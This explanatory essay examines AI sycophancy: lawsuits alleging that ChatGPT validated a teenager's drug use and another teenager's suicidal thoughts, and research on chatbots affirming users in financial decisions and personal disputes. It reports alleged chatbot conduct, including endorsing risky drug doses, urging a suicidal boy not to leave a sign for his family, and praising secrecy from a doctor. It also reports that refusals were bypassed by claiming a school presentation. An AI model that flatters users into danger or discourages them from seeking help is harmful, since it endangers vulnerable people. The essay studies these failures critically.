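Turner-Scott told SFGATE she did not have the energy to sue. But in May 2026 she and Nelson's stepfather, Angus Scott, filed a complaint with nine claims, including wrongful death, defective design and negligence through the unauthorized practice of medicine. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* quotes their allegation that ChatGPT "became a validator of harmful behaviors". They want the court to suspend ChatGPT Health, a service that lets users link their medical records to the chatbot, and to require that ChatGPT be built to refuse questions about illicit drugs.

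Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports a reply from OpenAI similar to the one the company later gave in the Wan case. OpenAI also said that current safeguards are meant to identify distress and guide people to help.

One of the family's lawyers overstates a point in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, saying that the chatbot recommended the drugs without "even the most basic warning" that the mix could be fatal. The logs contain warnings from that same night, and the complaint cites a message about how such mixtures stop people's breathing. The better argument is that ChatGPT warned him and then made a recommendation anyway. The recommendation was safe only if a condition held, and ChatGPT left it to a teenager who was already intoxicated to check that condition after midnight.

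GPT-4o could plausibly have caused the change, but this is hard to establish from one user. Over the same months, Nelson learned to reword his questions, the stored notes about him accumulated, and his chats grew longer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation continues. PPC Land's earliest dated example of detailed drug advice is from December 2024, more than six months after GPT-4o's release.

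### The thought between craving and use

In *Cognitive Therapy of Substance Abuse* (1993), Aaron Beck, Fred Wright, Cory Newman and Bruce Liese call this kind of permission a "permission-giving belief", a thought such as "just this once" or "I've earned it" that comes between craving a drug and using it.

A man who has stopped drinking might come home after a terrible day at work. The bad day is the trigger, and it activates beliefs he already holds about alcohol, such as that he can't relax without it. He briefly thinks "a drink would fix this", and then he craves one. He may still do nothing, because he also wants to stay sober. Then he thinks that one evening doesn't count, and the conflict eases. He works out practical matters, such as which shop is still open, and he drinks. His guilt the next day can become a new trigger.

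In the model from the first section, craving raises B, the expected benefit, and "I've earned it" lowers G, the cost of acting without a justification. But these therapists also count thoughts such as "one won't hurt me" as permission-giving. Those are beliefs about risk and would lower p instead, so the clinical term covers more than the license effect.

A chatbot's answer could take the place of a permission-giving thought and also provide the practical plan that comes next. ChatGPT did both in one message when it told Nelson he was doing this right. An answer from outside may also be harder to dismiss. Therapists teach patients to notice the permission-giving thought and prepare a reply to it, such as "I said that last week too". This is easier when patients recognize the thought as their own excuse. According to PPC Land's description of the complaint, Nelson thought that ChatGPT "had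 to be right" because it could draw on the whole internet.

The chatbot may play only a small part. Most people can think of "just this once" unaided, and someone with a strong craving will accept a poor excuse. Much of the research on these beliefs is correlational. People who hold them tend to use more, but heavy users have more to excuse, and some may form the belief afterward. Nelson's exchange doesn't fit the sequence neatly either, since he was already high and was talking about a future occasion rather than resisting a craving then.

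### When the wish is not settled

Unlike the swimmer's steady wish to cross the lake, a wish to die is often mixed with a wish to live, and it often passes. In 1977 Maria Kovacs and Aaron Beck found that many people in the hospital after a suicide attempt had wanted both to live and to die. In 1978 Richard Seiden reported on 515 people who had been stopped from making an attempt, some of them decades earlier. About 94 percent were still alive or had died of natural causes. People who are stopped may be more ambivalent than those who die, so the figure may not hold for everyone at risk. In the United States, anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 at any hour, and many other countries have similar lines.

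For a person this divided, an affirming answer may go beyond permission and determine which of two conflicting wishes they act on. That is closer to persuasion, and it also means that a caring reply has a real chance of helping.

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his anxiety. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025. *'Suicide coach': Parents sue OpenAI for ChatGPT's role in son's death* (Courthouse News, 2025) calls it the first known wrongful death suit against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT was working as designed when it continually validated "whatever Adam expressed", including his most self-destructive thoughts. When he wrote that thinking about suicide calmed him, the chatbot allegedly answered that many anxious people find comfort in such thoughts.

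A therapist might also tell a patient that such thoughts are common, because shame keeps people from talking about them, but would then ask about the danger and involve other people. The complaint, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2025), similarly contrasts the chatbot with a trusted person, who might have "responded with concern" and encouraged him to get professional help.

The allegations about secrecy may be more serious. Raine told ChatGPT that he felt close only to it and to his brother. According to the complaint, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", whereas the chatbot had seen everything and was still his friend. His parents also allege that he wrote of wanting to leave a sign for his family to find, so that someone would stop him, and that the chatbot urged him not to. Wanting to be stopped suggests that he had not firmly decided to die.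 If the exchange happened as they describe, ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking help that part of him wanted.

There was similar secrecy in Wan's case, where the chatbot praised her for keeping her plan from a doctor. In both cases, the secrecy made it less likely that anyone would object.

### OpenAI's defense and the state of the litigation

OpenAI answered the Raine complaint in November 2025. It argued that Raine had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that the complaint quoted his chats selectively and that he had broken the terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from getting around its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT the way it was built to work.

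The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Fortune (2025) reports the parents' allegation that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, and a chatbot could have offered them a hundred times and still validated Raine's thoughts in many other messages. His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what he might have done without ChatGPT, as Wan's earlier dose changes are in her case, but they do not show that its answers made no difference. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a court will have to judge ChatGPT's role in Raine's death from a record that the public has only partly seen.

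It may be some time before one does. On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', to be coordinated despite an objection from one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August another judge, Ethan Schulman, was still settling which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits from October that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the group.

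### Conversations about suicide

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. The company cautioned that such conversations are rare enough to be hard to detect and count.

The number doesn't show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, because any service with so many users will hear from some who have considered suicide. In US government surveys, about one adult in 20 reports having seriously considered it in the past year. But with this many users, even rare failures would affect many people. If each of these users had only one such conversation a week, and one in 100 went badly, that would be 12,000 bad conversations a week.

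OpenAI also tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. It rated 91 percent of the responses acceptable, up from 77 percent for the previous version. Because OpenAI set the standard and chose hard cases, the remaining 9 percent is not an estimate of how often real conversations fail.

Outside tests have had mixed results. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones. For the questions in between, how often the chatbots answered did not closely match the clinicians' ratings. The study tested single questions, whereas Raine and Nelson had conversations that lasted for months.

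A 2026 test of ChatGPT Health by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues used 60 medical cases, each in 16 variations. The service underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice shifted, mostly toward less urgent care, when a friend or relative in the description played down the symptoms. Its crisis messages about suicide appeared less reliably when the person described a specific plan, which is when the danger is usually greater. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of failures in a feature meant to warn parents.

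### The dispute over harm reduction

Harm reduction is the public health approach of making drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop first. Its supporters would see the refusal Nelson got in 2023 as a failure. He had said he was afraid of an overdose, and he left without learning how to recognize one or when to call an ambulance. People who get no answer from a chatbot can instead ask friends or strangers on a forum, who may know less.

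Good evidence supports the approach. Brandon Marshall and colleagues reported in 2011 that after Vancouver opened a supervised injection site in 2003, fatal overdoses fell by 35 percent in the surrounding blocks and by 9 percent in the rest of the city. But that site had nurses who could step in, which a chatbot cannot do. A closer comparison is drug checking, in which chemists test what people have bought. At an English music festival in 2016, Fiona Measham found that people who learned that their drugs were not what they had paid for were much more likely to hand over the rest for disposal. Accurate information changed what they did without anyone having to approve or forbid anything.

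The opposing argument is that a personal plan can read as approval even when each fact in it is correct. Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the Associated Press that a chatbot differs from a search engine because it produces "a bespoke plan for the individual" and people see it as a trusted companion. In 2025 his organization's researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, eating disorders and self-harm. They classified more than half of 1,200 responses as harmful. Nearly half the time, the chatbot added information the researchers hadn't asked for, such as a playlist for a party with drugs. When it refused, they could often get an answer by claiming that the question was for a presentation. The center campaigns for stricter rules and chose prompts likely to expose failures, so its figures don't describe ordinary use, but the tests do show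 that refusals were often easy to get around.

Nelson's logs support both sides. In a single message, ChatGPT praised his "good harm reduction instincts" and endorsed taking more, which would increase the harm. A drug counselor would hardly call that harm reduction. Smolin also objected that the blurred-vision answer left out the danger, and harm reduction is supposed to provide accurate information about danger.

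Accuracy is a separate problem. SFGATE reports that the version Nelson used scored 32 percent on realistic conversations and zero on the hardest ones in OpenAI's own health benchmark. The scores are percentages of the points available under doctors' grading criteria, so they don't mean that two thirds of its answers were unsafe. Newer models score much higher. But the case for answering drug questions still depends on the answers being right, and a model that is right about the drugs may not know what else the person has taken.

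There is little direct evidence about what people do after a chatbot refuses them, so nobody can say whether the refusals that Nelson's parents want would prevent more overdoses than they cause. Refusing to give suicide instructions is an easier choice, because there is no safer version to give instead. But refusing to discuss suicide isn't the cautious option. Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014 and found no sign that asking people about suicidal thoughts makes those thoughts more likely.

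## Investors who want to take more risk

Approval was dangerous for Bowen Wan and Sam Nelson because the acts were dangerous. Financial risk is different, because people can also lose out by avoiding it. Someone who keeps thirty years of retirement savings in a bank account gives up most of what the stock market might have earned them. Economists have studied what human advisers approve of and how that approval affects their clients.

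### Which plans advisers approve

For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained people to financial advisers to pose as clients, each with a different portfolio. Some appeared to chase returns, buying whatever had recently gone up. Others held their employer's stock, or index funds, which copy a whole market and charge very little. Chasing returns is good for an adviser's business, while index funds leave the adviser little to earn.

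The advisers encouraged clients to chase returns. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when a client already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio of index funds. If they had only wanted to please clients, they would have approved of the index funds too. Their approval seems to have depended more on their own income than on the client's wishes, which makes it different from sycophancy.

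The clients were acting, though, with no real leanings and no savings at stake, so the study shows when advisers give approval but not how approval affects an investor. A chatbot that earns no commission also doesn't have this incentive, although its developer may have other reasons to keep users happy.

### Paying for peace of mind

Professional fund managers do worse on average than the market after fees, yet people keep hiring them. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015), in *Money Doctors*, explain this by comparing managers to doctors. Many people are too nervous to take financial risks alone, and a manager they trust makes the risk easier to bear. The trust comes from personal contact, familiarity and advertising rather than past results, so the manager needs no skill at picking investments.

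A simplified version of their model shows how this works. An investor divides her savings between a safe account and a risky fund. The best share to put in the fund is

x = R / (γV)

where R is the extra return she expects from the fund, V is the variance of that return (a measure of how widely it swings), and γ is her aversion to risk. If R is 5 percent, V is 0.04 and γ is 2.5, the best share is 0.05 / (2.5 × 0.04), or 50 percent. If anxiety makes the variance feel twice as large, she invests only 25 percent. An adviser who removes the anxiety therefore doubles her stake without telling her anything new about the fund.

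Suppose that the adviser charges 1 percent a year of the money in the fund. The investor's extra return falls to 4 percent, and she invests 40 percent of her savings. She trails the market after fees, but she expects to earn an extra 1.6 percent on her total savings, compared with 1.25 percent if she had stayed anxious and invested alone.

The last column of the table subtracts the penalty for the true risk, (γ/2)x²V, from her expected extra return. The result is the certain gain she would find equally attractive if she were calm.

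| Investor's situation | Share in the fund | Expected extra return | Value after true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious, no adviser | 25% | 1.25% | 0.94% |
| Calm, free adviser | 50% | 2.50% | 1.25% |
| Calm, adviser charging 1% | 40% | 1.60% | 0.80% |
| Overconfident, feels half the true variance | 100% | 5.00% | 0% |

Free reassurance helps the investor if it takes her from 25 to 50 percent, but hurts her if it takes her from 50 to 100 percent, where the risk cancels the whole gain. An adviser who doesn't know where a client started therefore can't tell whether permission to take more risk will help or harm them.

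Whether she should pay for reassurance is harder to settle. Judged by the true risk, she is worse off with the adviser who charges 1 percent than she was investing alone. Gennaioli and colleagues nevertheless consider such clients better off, because they treat anxiety as a real harm. Counting it lowers the value of investing alone to about 0.63 percent, which makes the adviser worth the fee. Someone who regards the anxiety as a mistake would say she overpaid.

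In the model, her portfolio also can't show whether trust gave her a license or changed her beliefs, because her choice depends only on the product of γ and V. She invests 25 percent whether she dislikes risk twice as much or believes the fund is twice as variable. Gennaioli and colleagues describe trust both as reducing the discomfort of risk, which would be a license effect, and as narrowing the range of returns an investor expects, which would be an information effect.

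Trust can harm clients when they are too hopeful. In the model, managers earn more by going along with a client's enthusiasm than by correcting it, because an excited client invests more and accepts higher fees. Gennaioli and colleagues give the example of the late 1990s, when managers had reason to buy internet stocks for their clients even if they knew the prices were too high.

In *Trust and Delegated Investing*, Weber, Germann and Loos tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants first played a game that showed how much money each manager would return to someone who had trusted them. As investors, they then took substantially more risk with the more trustworthy managers, even at a higher cost. Returning money in a game doesn't demonstrate investment skill, so the result supports the theory. But the game might also have reassured investors that the manager would not cheat them, which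 is a belief about risk.

### How chatbots respond to a wish for risk

A chatbot could in principle do the money doctor's job for free. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had 1,000 American adults write requests for financial advice, then simulated the lives of people who followed GPT-5.2's answers. More than 99 percent of them would own stocks, mostly through diversified funds. Individual stocks, gold and cryptocurrency made up only a few percent. The advice would also give nearly everyone over 30 a sizable savings reserve. This would be helpful permission for someone who has stayed out of the market only because of nerves. But the simulation assumes that people do what the model recommends.

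Investors who ask AI models for more risk usually get riskier portfolios. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented clients and measured which facts about the clients best predicted the recommended portfolios. For most of the models, the client's own statement about risk accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight, and income accounted for very little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, spread the weight more evenly. The imbalance matters because a client who is willing to take risks may be unable to absorb a loss, for example because of an insecure job and high rent.

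*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of that one statement. The researchers described 800 real American households to seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each household had answered the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009, choosing one of four statements, from taking no financial risks to taking substantial ones. The researchers changed only the household's answer and kept every other fact the same. For households that had changed their answer, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Asking a model the identical question twice moved it by about 4 points at most.

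Human advisers seem to react less to an investor's stated risk tolerance than language models do. Bakshi and colleagues cite a study by Rumpf and others in which a language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to it as that of professionals and laypeople.

A user who wants to buy more stocks can therefore get the model to recommend it by describing themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. The percentage it recommends reflects what the user already wanted, though it may look like an independent judgment. This is not necessarily sycophancy, because regulators expect advice to reflect how much risk a client is willing to take, and only the client can decide that. The mistake is letting that willingness override every other consideration.

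Bakshi and colleagues also tried to make the advice steadier. Warning the models that people often change their answers reduced the swings for most models, but it also led the models to recommend 22 percent in stocks, instead of 4 percent, to clients who had refused all risk. Asking the client about a changed answer worked better. In a scripted test, when the client explained that they had picked the wrong statement, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client confirmed the change, the models still responded to it fully. Asking catches mistakes, but someone looking for permission would confirm the bolder answer.

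Models may also drop an objection when a user pushes back. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who plans to borrow $50,000 to buy cryptocurrency. After the model raises concerns, the user replies that they have a clear exit plan and only want help finding a good interest rate. The sycophantic reply suggests lenders and also gives approval the user did not ask for in that message, agreeing that they have "clearly thought this through." In the better reply, the model accepts that the decision is the user's, points out that the interest rate matters much less than the plan, and offers to help with the loan once they have examined the plan.

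A user's stated preference may influence a model more than outright contradiction does. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on financial tasks with known answers. The models' performance fell only slightly to modestly when users disputed a correct answer, but most of the models failed when they received information about the user's preferences that conflicted with the correct answer. A choice of portfolio has no known correct answer, so preferences could plausibly matter even more there.

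### Whether people take more risk after asking

There is much less evidence about what investors do with a chatbot's advice. The most useful experiment is in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), by Choi, Kim and colleagues, who recruited 400 South Korean employees whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. Participants divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, saw a portfolio from an AI, and could then revise their own. A random half saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, with 30 percent in one very risky product, and the rest saw a cautious one from GPT-4o. A computer simulation of each participant's final portfolio determined a bonus of up to 30,000 won, or roughly $20.

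About 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in people's final portfolios (95 percent confidence interval 30 to 43 percent). Of all participants, 81 percent changed their portfolios. Of those, 95 percent moved toward the AI's portfolio, on average about halfway. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference, much as giving reasons added nothing in the moral dilemmas that Landes and colleagues used.

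Aggressive advice therefore left people with riskier pensions than cautious advice did. But the average portfolio also moved toward the cautious recommendation, which looks more like people following advice than seeking permission. Some participants may still have treated the aggressive portfolio as permission to take more risk, without this showing in the averages. The researchers recorded what people first chose, but not whether they had wanted something riskier and held back. Everyone also received one of two fixed portfolios, whereas chatbot users can say what they want and get advice that fits it.

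Some participants may have adopted a false belief to justify their decisions. After deciding, 27 percent said that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3 percent. Those who wrongly believed it revised their portfolios as much as others did, but less in the direction of the advice. The belief may instead have come first and caused them to resist the advice.

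An AI may also be less reassuring than a person. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment that gave customers of a German savings bank money to invest in personal loans. Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had made the final decision than when it came from an AI alone, especially for riskier loans. A follow-up online experiment traced the difference to emotional trust and found no sign that people thought the banker's involvement had improved the advice. This fits the money doctors theory well. However, the experiment measured how closely customers followed the advice, and following it can mean investing less. The AI was also a specialized prediction model that customers could not talk to.

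A chatbot's manner might give these investors some of the comfort they lack. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, a 2025 paper by McCreadie and colleagues, reports that users were more satisfied with an extroverted AI adviser and felt more emotional trust in it, even though it gave worse advice. Those users could have taken bad risks more confidently, but liking the adviser doesn't mean they would have acted on its approval.

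No study described here directly tests whether people who already want to take more risk do so because a chatbot approves. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) comes closest, because it recorded people's leanings and included a comparison without advice. Its experiment's 30 tasks included portfolio and stock-forecasting tasks.

Surveys of people's losses can't fill this gap. PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a Pearl.com survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19 percent said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl.com is a platform for professional services, so it benefits if people distrust free advice from AI. Even if every answer was honest, the figure doesn't show how many people gained money, or how many would have made the same investment without asking.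 Sound investments also lose money in some years, and cautious advice can lead to losses, for example if someone follows it and sells just before prices recover. Someone who lost money on a plan they already favored also has a reason to remember it as the chatbot's idea.

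## Does ordinary AI advice push people further the way they lean?

If chatbots tend to take the user's side, they might push people further toward what they already wanted to do. Researchers tested this in two large studies in 2026, and the results seem to conflict. In one, affirming answers made people more certain that they had been right in a quarrel and less willing to make peace. In the other, people with opposite leanings made more similar choices after talking to a chatbot, even though it had mostly supported each person's initial leaning.

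### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts such as faking a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. They calculated the share of answers that explicitly affirmed the act, excluding answers that took no clear position.

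On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero. The researchers picked only posts in which the forum's verdict went against the writer, and the models affirmed the writer in 51 percent of them. For the advice requests, humans affirmed the action 39 percent of the time, and the gap was 48 points. The models also affirmed 47 percent of the harmful acts. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

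The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute that the forum had judged against them, then read a reply that either affirmed or condemned what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, those with the affirming chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" than those with the disapproving one, and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the imagined disputes, 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for repair. Participants also wrote to the other person, and 50 percent apologized or admitted fault after affirming replies, compared with 75 percent after disapproving ones.

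A warm, humanlike tone did not change these effects. Telling participants that a person had written the reply did not change them either, which matches what Leib and colleagues found with advice to lie.

These results look like a license effect, since apologizing is unpleasant and being in the right is a good reason not to do it. They could also partly reflect an information effect. The affirming replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, so some participants may have apologized less because they weren't reminded of it. The main comparisons also did not separate people who already wanted to avoid an apology from people who were undecided.

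### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann had about 1,500 American adults each complete ten of 30 tasks, which included splitting money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and rating a government policy. After reading each task, and before getting any advice, participants chose which of two ways they leaned, such as "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". They then decided without a chat, after talking to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or after talking to a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chats ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and lasted up to four minutes. Unless participants edited it, their opening message to the chatbot stated which way they leaned.

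The ordinary chatbot favored the user's side. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't, and about 62 percent of the arguments it raised were supportive.

Without a chat, the average choices of people leaning toward a higher number and people leaning toward a lower one were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After the ordinary chat, those leaning high chose 0.11 standard deviations lower, and those leaning low chose 0.10 higher. The gap shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth.

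The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. By a lenient statistical standard (p < 0.10), ten tasks showed convergence and one showed divergence. The one that diverged asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks, chance could easily produce one such result. Convergence was about as strong in tasks with a moral side as in the others.

The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely than the ordinary one to raise an argument that supported the user. After talking to it, people were only 0.03 standard deviations closer together than without a chat, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.10 of convergence to 0.04 of divergence, so the chatbot is unlikely to push people much further apart on average. The ordinary chatbot brought people closer together, and the extra sycophancy removed nearly all of that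 effect.

Much of that convergence seems to come from information. In tasks with a correct answer, people's accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations after the ordinary chat. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts or gave more arguments against the user's leaning, but longer chats made no clear difference. There was no sign that supportive arguments made the opposing ones easier to accept. These last comparisons are only correlations, because users helped shape what the chatbot wrote.

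People also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, even in tasks with no correct answer. This could be because they felt they had permission to do what they already wanted, or because they had learned something useful.

### What experts expected and what users liked

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers, mostly from fields such as economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the experiment's result. Assuming that the chatbot was sycophantic, 82.3 percent expected it to make people's choices diverge. Only 10 percent predicted that choices would converge at least as much as they did. The survey had asked the researchers about sycophancy just before they made their predictions, which may have led them to overestimate its effects.

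Most of the experts who predicted convergence did so because they thought sycophancy would backfire, perhaps because obvious flattery would lead people to reconsider. If that were right, the more sycophantic chatbot should have produced more convergence, but it produced less.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, people rated affirming replies as better and were about 13 percent more inclined to return to their source. Both results make sense if people like agreement up to a point, because Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval,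 while Conlon and Schwardmann compared moderate agreement with a lot of it.

Participants could also say which tasks they would rather discuss with a chatbot. They asked for the chatbot more often in tasks that were complex or had a correct answer, and less often in moral ones. They seemed to want help more than permission, although the moral tasks involved no more than a few dollars.

To check whether ordinary chatbots are becoming more sycophantic than the one in the experiment, the researchers sent the standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, some released as recently as 2026. All gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about three quarters were less one-sided than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version. There has been no clear trend since 2024. The test covered only first replies, so it would not detect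 a model that starts out balanced but sides with the user after an hour of argument.

### How a user might correct for flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to lean their way and adjust for it, much as a shopper discounts a salesperson's praise. They describe this with a simple mathematical model. In slightly simplified notation, advice changes the gap between two users' choices by

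w × [2(s − e) − D]

where D is the gap before any advice, s is how far the AI shifts its advice toward each user's side, e is the shift that the users expect, and w is the weight they give to the advice after correcting for it.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have $1,000, and Ana plans to put $700 in stocks while Ben plans to put in $300. The AI's honest estimate of the best amount is $500 for both. If it shifts its advice by $100 toward each user's plan, it recommends $600 to Ana and $400 to Ben. Users who expect this shift will correct for it and recover the $500 estimate. If they then give equal weight to that estimate and their own plan, Ana invests $600 and Ben $400, so the gap between them halves from $400 to $200.

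| AI's shift | Shift they expect | Advice to Ana and Ben | What they invest | Gap (at first $400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $600 and $400 | $600 and $400 | $200 |
| $100 | $0 | $600 and $400 | $650 and $350 | $300 |
| $300 | $100 | $800 and $200 | $700 and $300 | $400 |
| $400 | $100 | $900 and $100 | $750 and $250 | $500 |

Even users who expect no flattery can end up closer together, as in the second row, because the AI's advice is still less extreme than their own plans. The third row resembles the result for the more sycophantic chatbot, which left the gap about the same as it would have been without advice. Only a larger unexpected shift drives people apart. The model also fits the finding that choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly, since they should have a better idea of what to expect. But frequent users may differ from others in many ways.

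The model assumes that users want to make the best choice, so it applies less well to users who want permission. Someone who wants an excuse has no reason to discount the AI's advice for flattery. If Ana only needs to be able to tell her husband that the AI recommended $900, it does not matter to her that she expected the AI to exaggerate.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model users who do not make the correction. These users reason correctly from evidence but wrongly assume that a chatbot's examples are a fair sample. If the chatbot picks examples that fit a user's current guess, each one makes the guess seem more likely without testing it. If 30 of 100 users start with the right guess, about 30 will still have it after their chats, but most of the 100 will be surer of whatever they believed.

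One study tested this by giving 557 people a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule and then received more sequences from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guesses "increases by two" learns little from 8-10-12, because it fits both the guess and the real rule, but 2-8-14 would show that the guess is wrong.

Among people who used GPT-5.1 with its normal behavior, 5.9 percent found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who received random even numbers. Their confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale, while confidence in the random-number group fell by 56.8 points. Among people whose chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and validating, 11.8 percent found the rule, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than praise.

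Participants had no reason to want the rule to be "increases by two", so the effect came from the information they received rather than from what they wanted to be true. The experiment also had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it shows that a chatbot can fail to correct people, but not that they would have done better alone.

Knowing about sycophancy may not fully protect people either. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated perfectly rational users and found that they could still become dangerously confident in false beliefs, even when the chatbot could not invent false claims, and even when users knew it might be sycophantic. This result is compatible with the convergence Conlon and Schwardmann found. In their model, users correct for the right amount of flattery on average, but a user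 whose chatbot is unusually sycophantic will still be misled.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A reply that disapproved | No chat |
| Outcome | Feeling in the right and willingness to repair a relationship | Decisions in 30 tasks |
| Stakes | Self-image and a relationship, real or imagined | Usually a few dollars, sometimes nothing |
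| What the AI had to go on | One person's side of a quarrel | A description of the task |

The comparison group may explain much of the disagreement. Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the experiments on quarrels had no group that went without AI. In one of them, the researchers also instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The groups may therefore have differed partly because disapproval made people less convinced they were right. In the experiment on real conflicts, people rated themselves as being in the right at about 5.2 on average after affirming chats and 4.2 after disapproving ones. If the average would have been 5.2 without any chat, affirmation had no effect on it.

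Conlon and Schwardmann's data show how much the choice of comparison matters. Neither of their chatbots drove people apart compared with no chat. But if they had compared only the two chatbots, they would have found that people who used the more sycophantic one were about 0.18 standard deviations further apart. That result would have sounded much more like the one from the quarrels.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. This is a reasonable argument against using a neutral chatbot, and it suggests that an answer can serve as permission without any praise. But it does not explain why they had no group that skipped the chat. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes experiments that compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. Some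 also included an AI that challenged users. These comparisons help separate the effects of being affirmed from those of being contradicted.

Tappin also objects to the claim that AI affirms people more often than humans do. The human answers came from strangers on Reddit and from advice columnists, but many people would otherwise take a quarrel to a spouse or friend, who might be just as affirming as a chatbot. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) add that Reddit users tend to be argumentative.

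Cheng and colleagues report that their results held when they used the judgments of paid online workers instead of those of Reddit users. Maier and colleagues made a more direct comparison, in which people discussed the same decision in live text chats with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. The AI explicitly or implicitly affirmed the user in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. Reddit's habits therefore don't account for the whole difference. But the human advisers were strangers too, so a sympathetic friend could still be as affirming as the AI.

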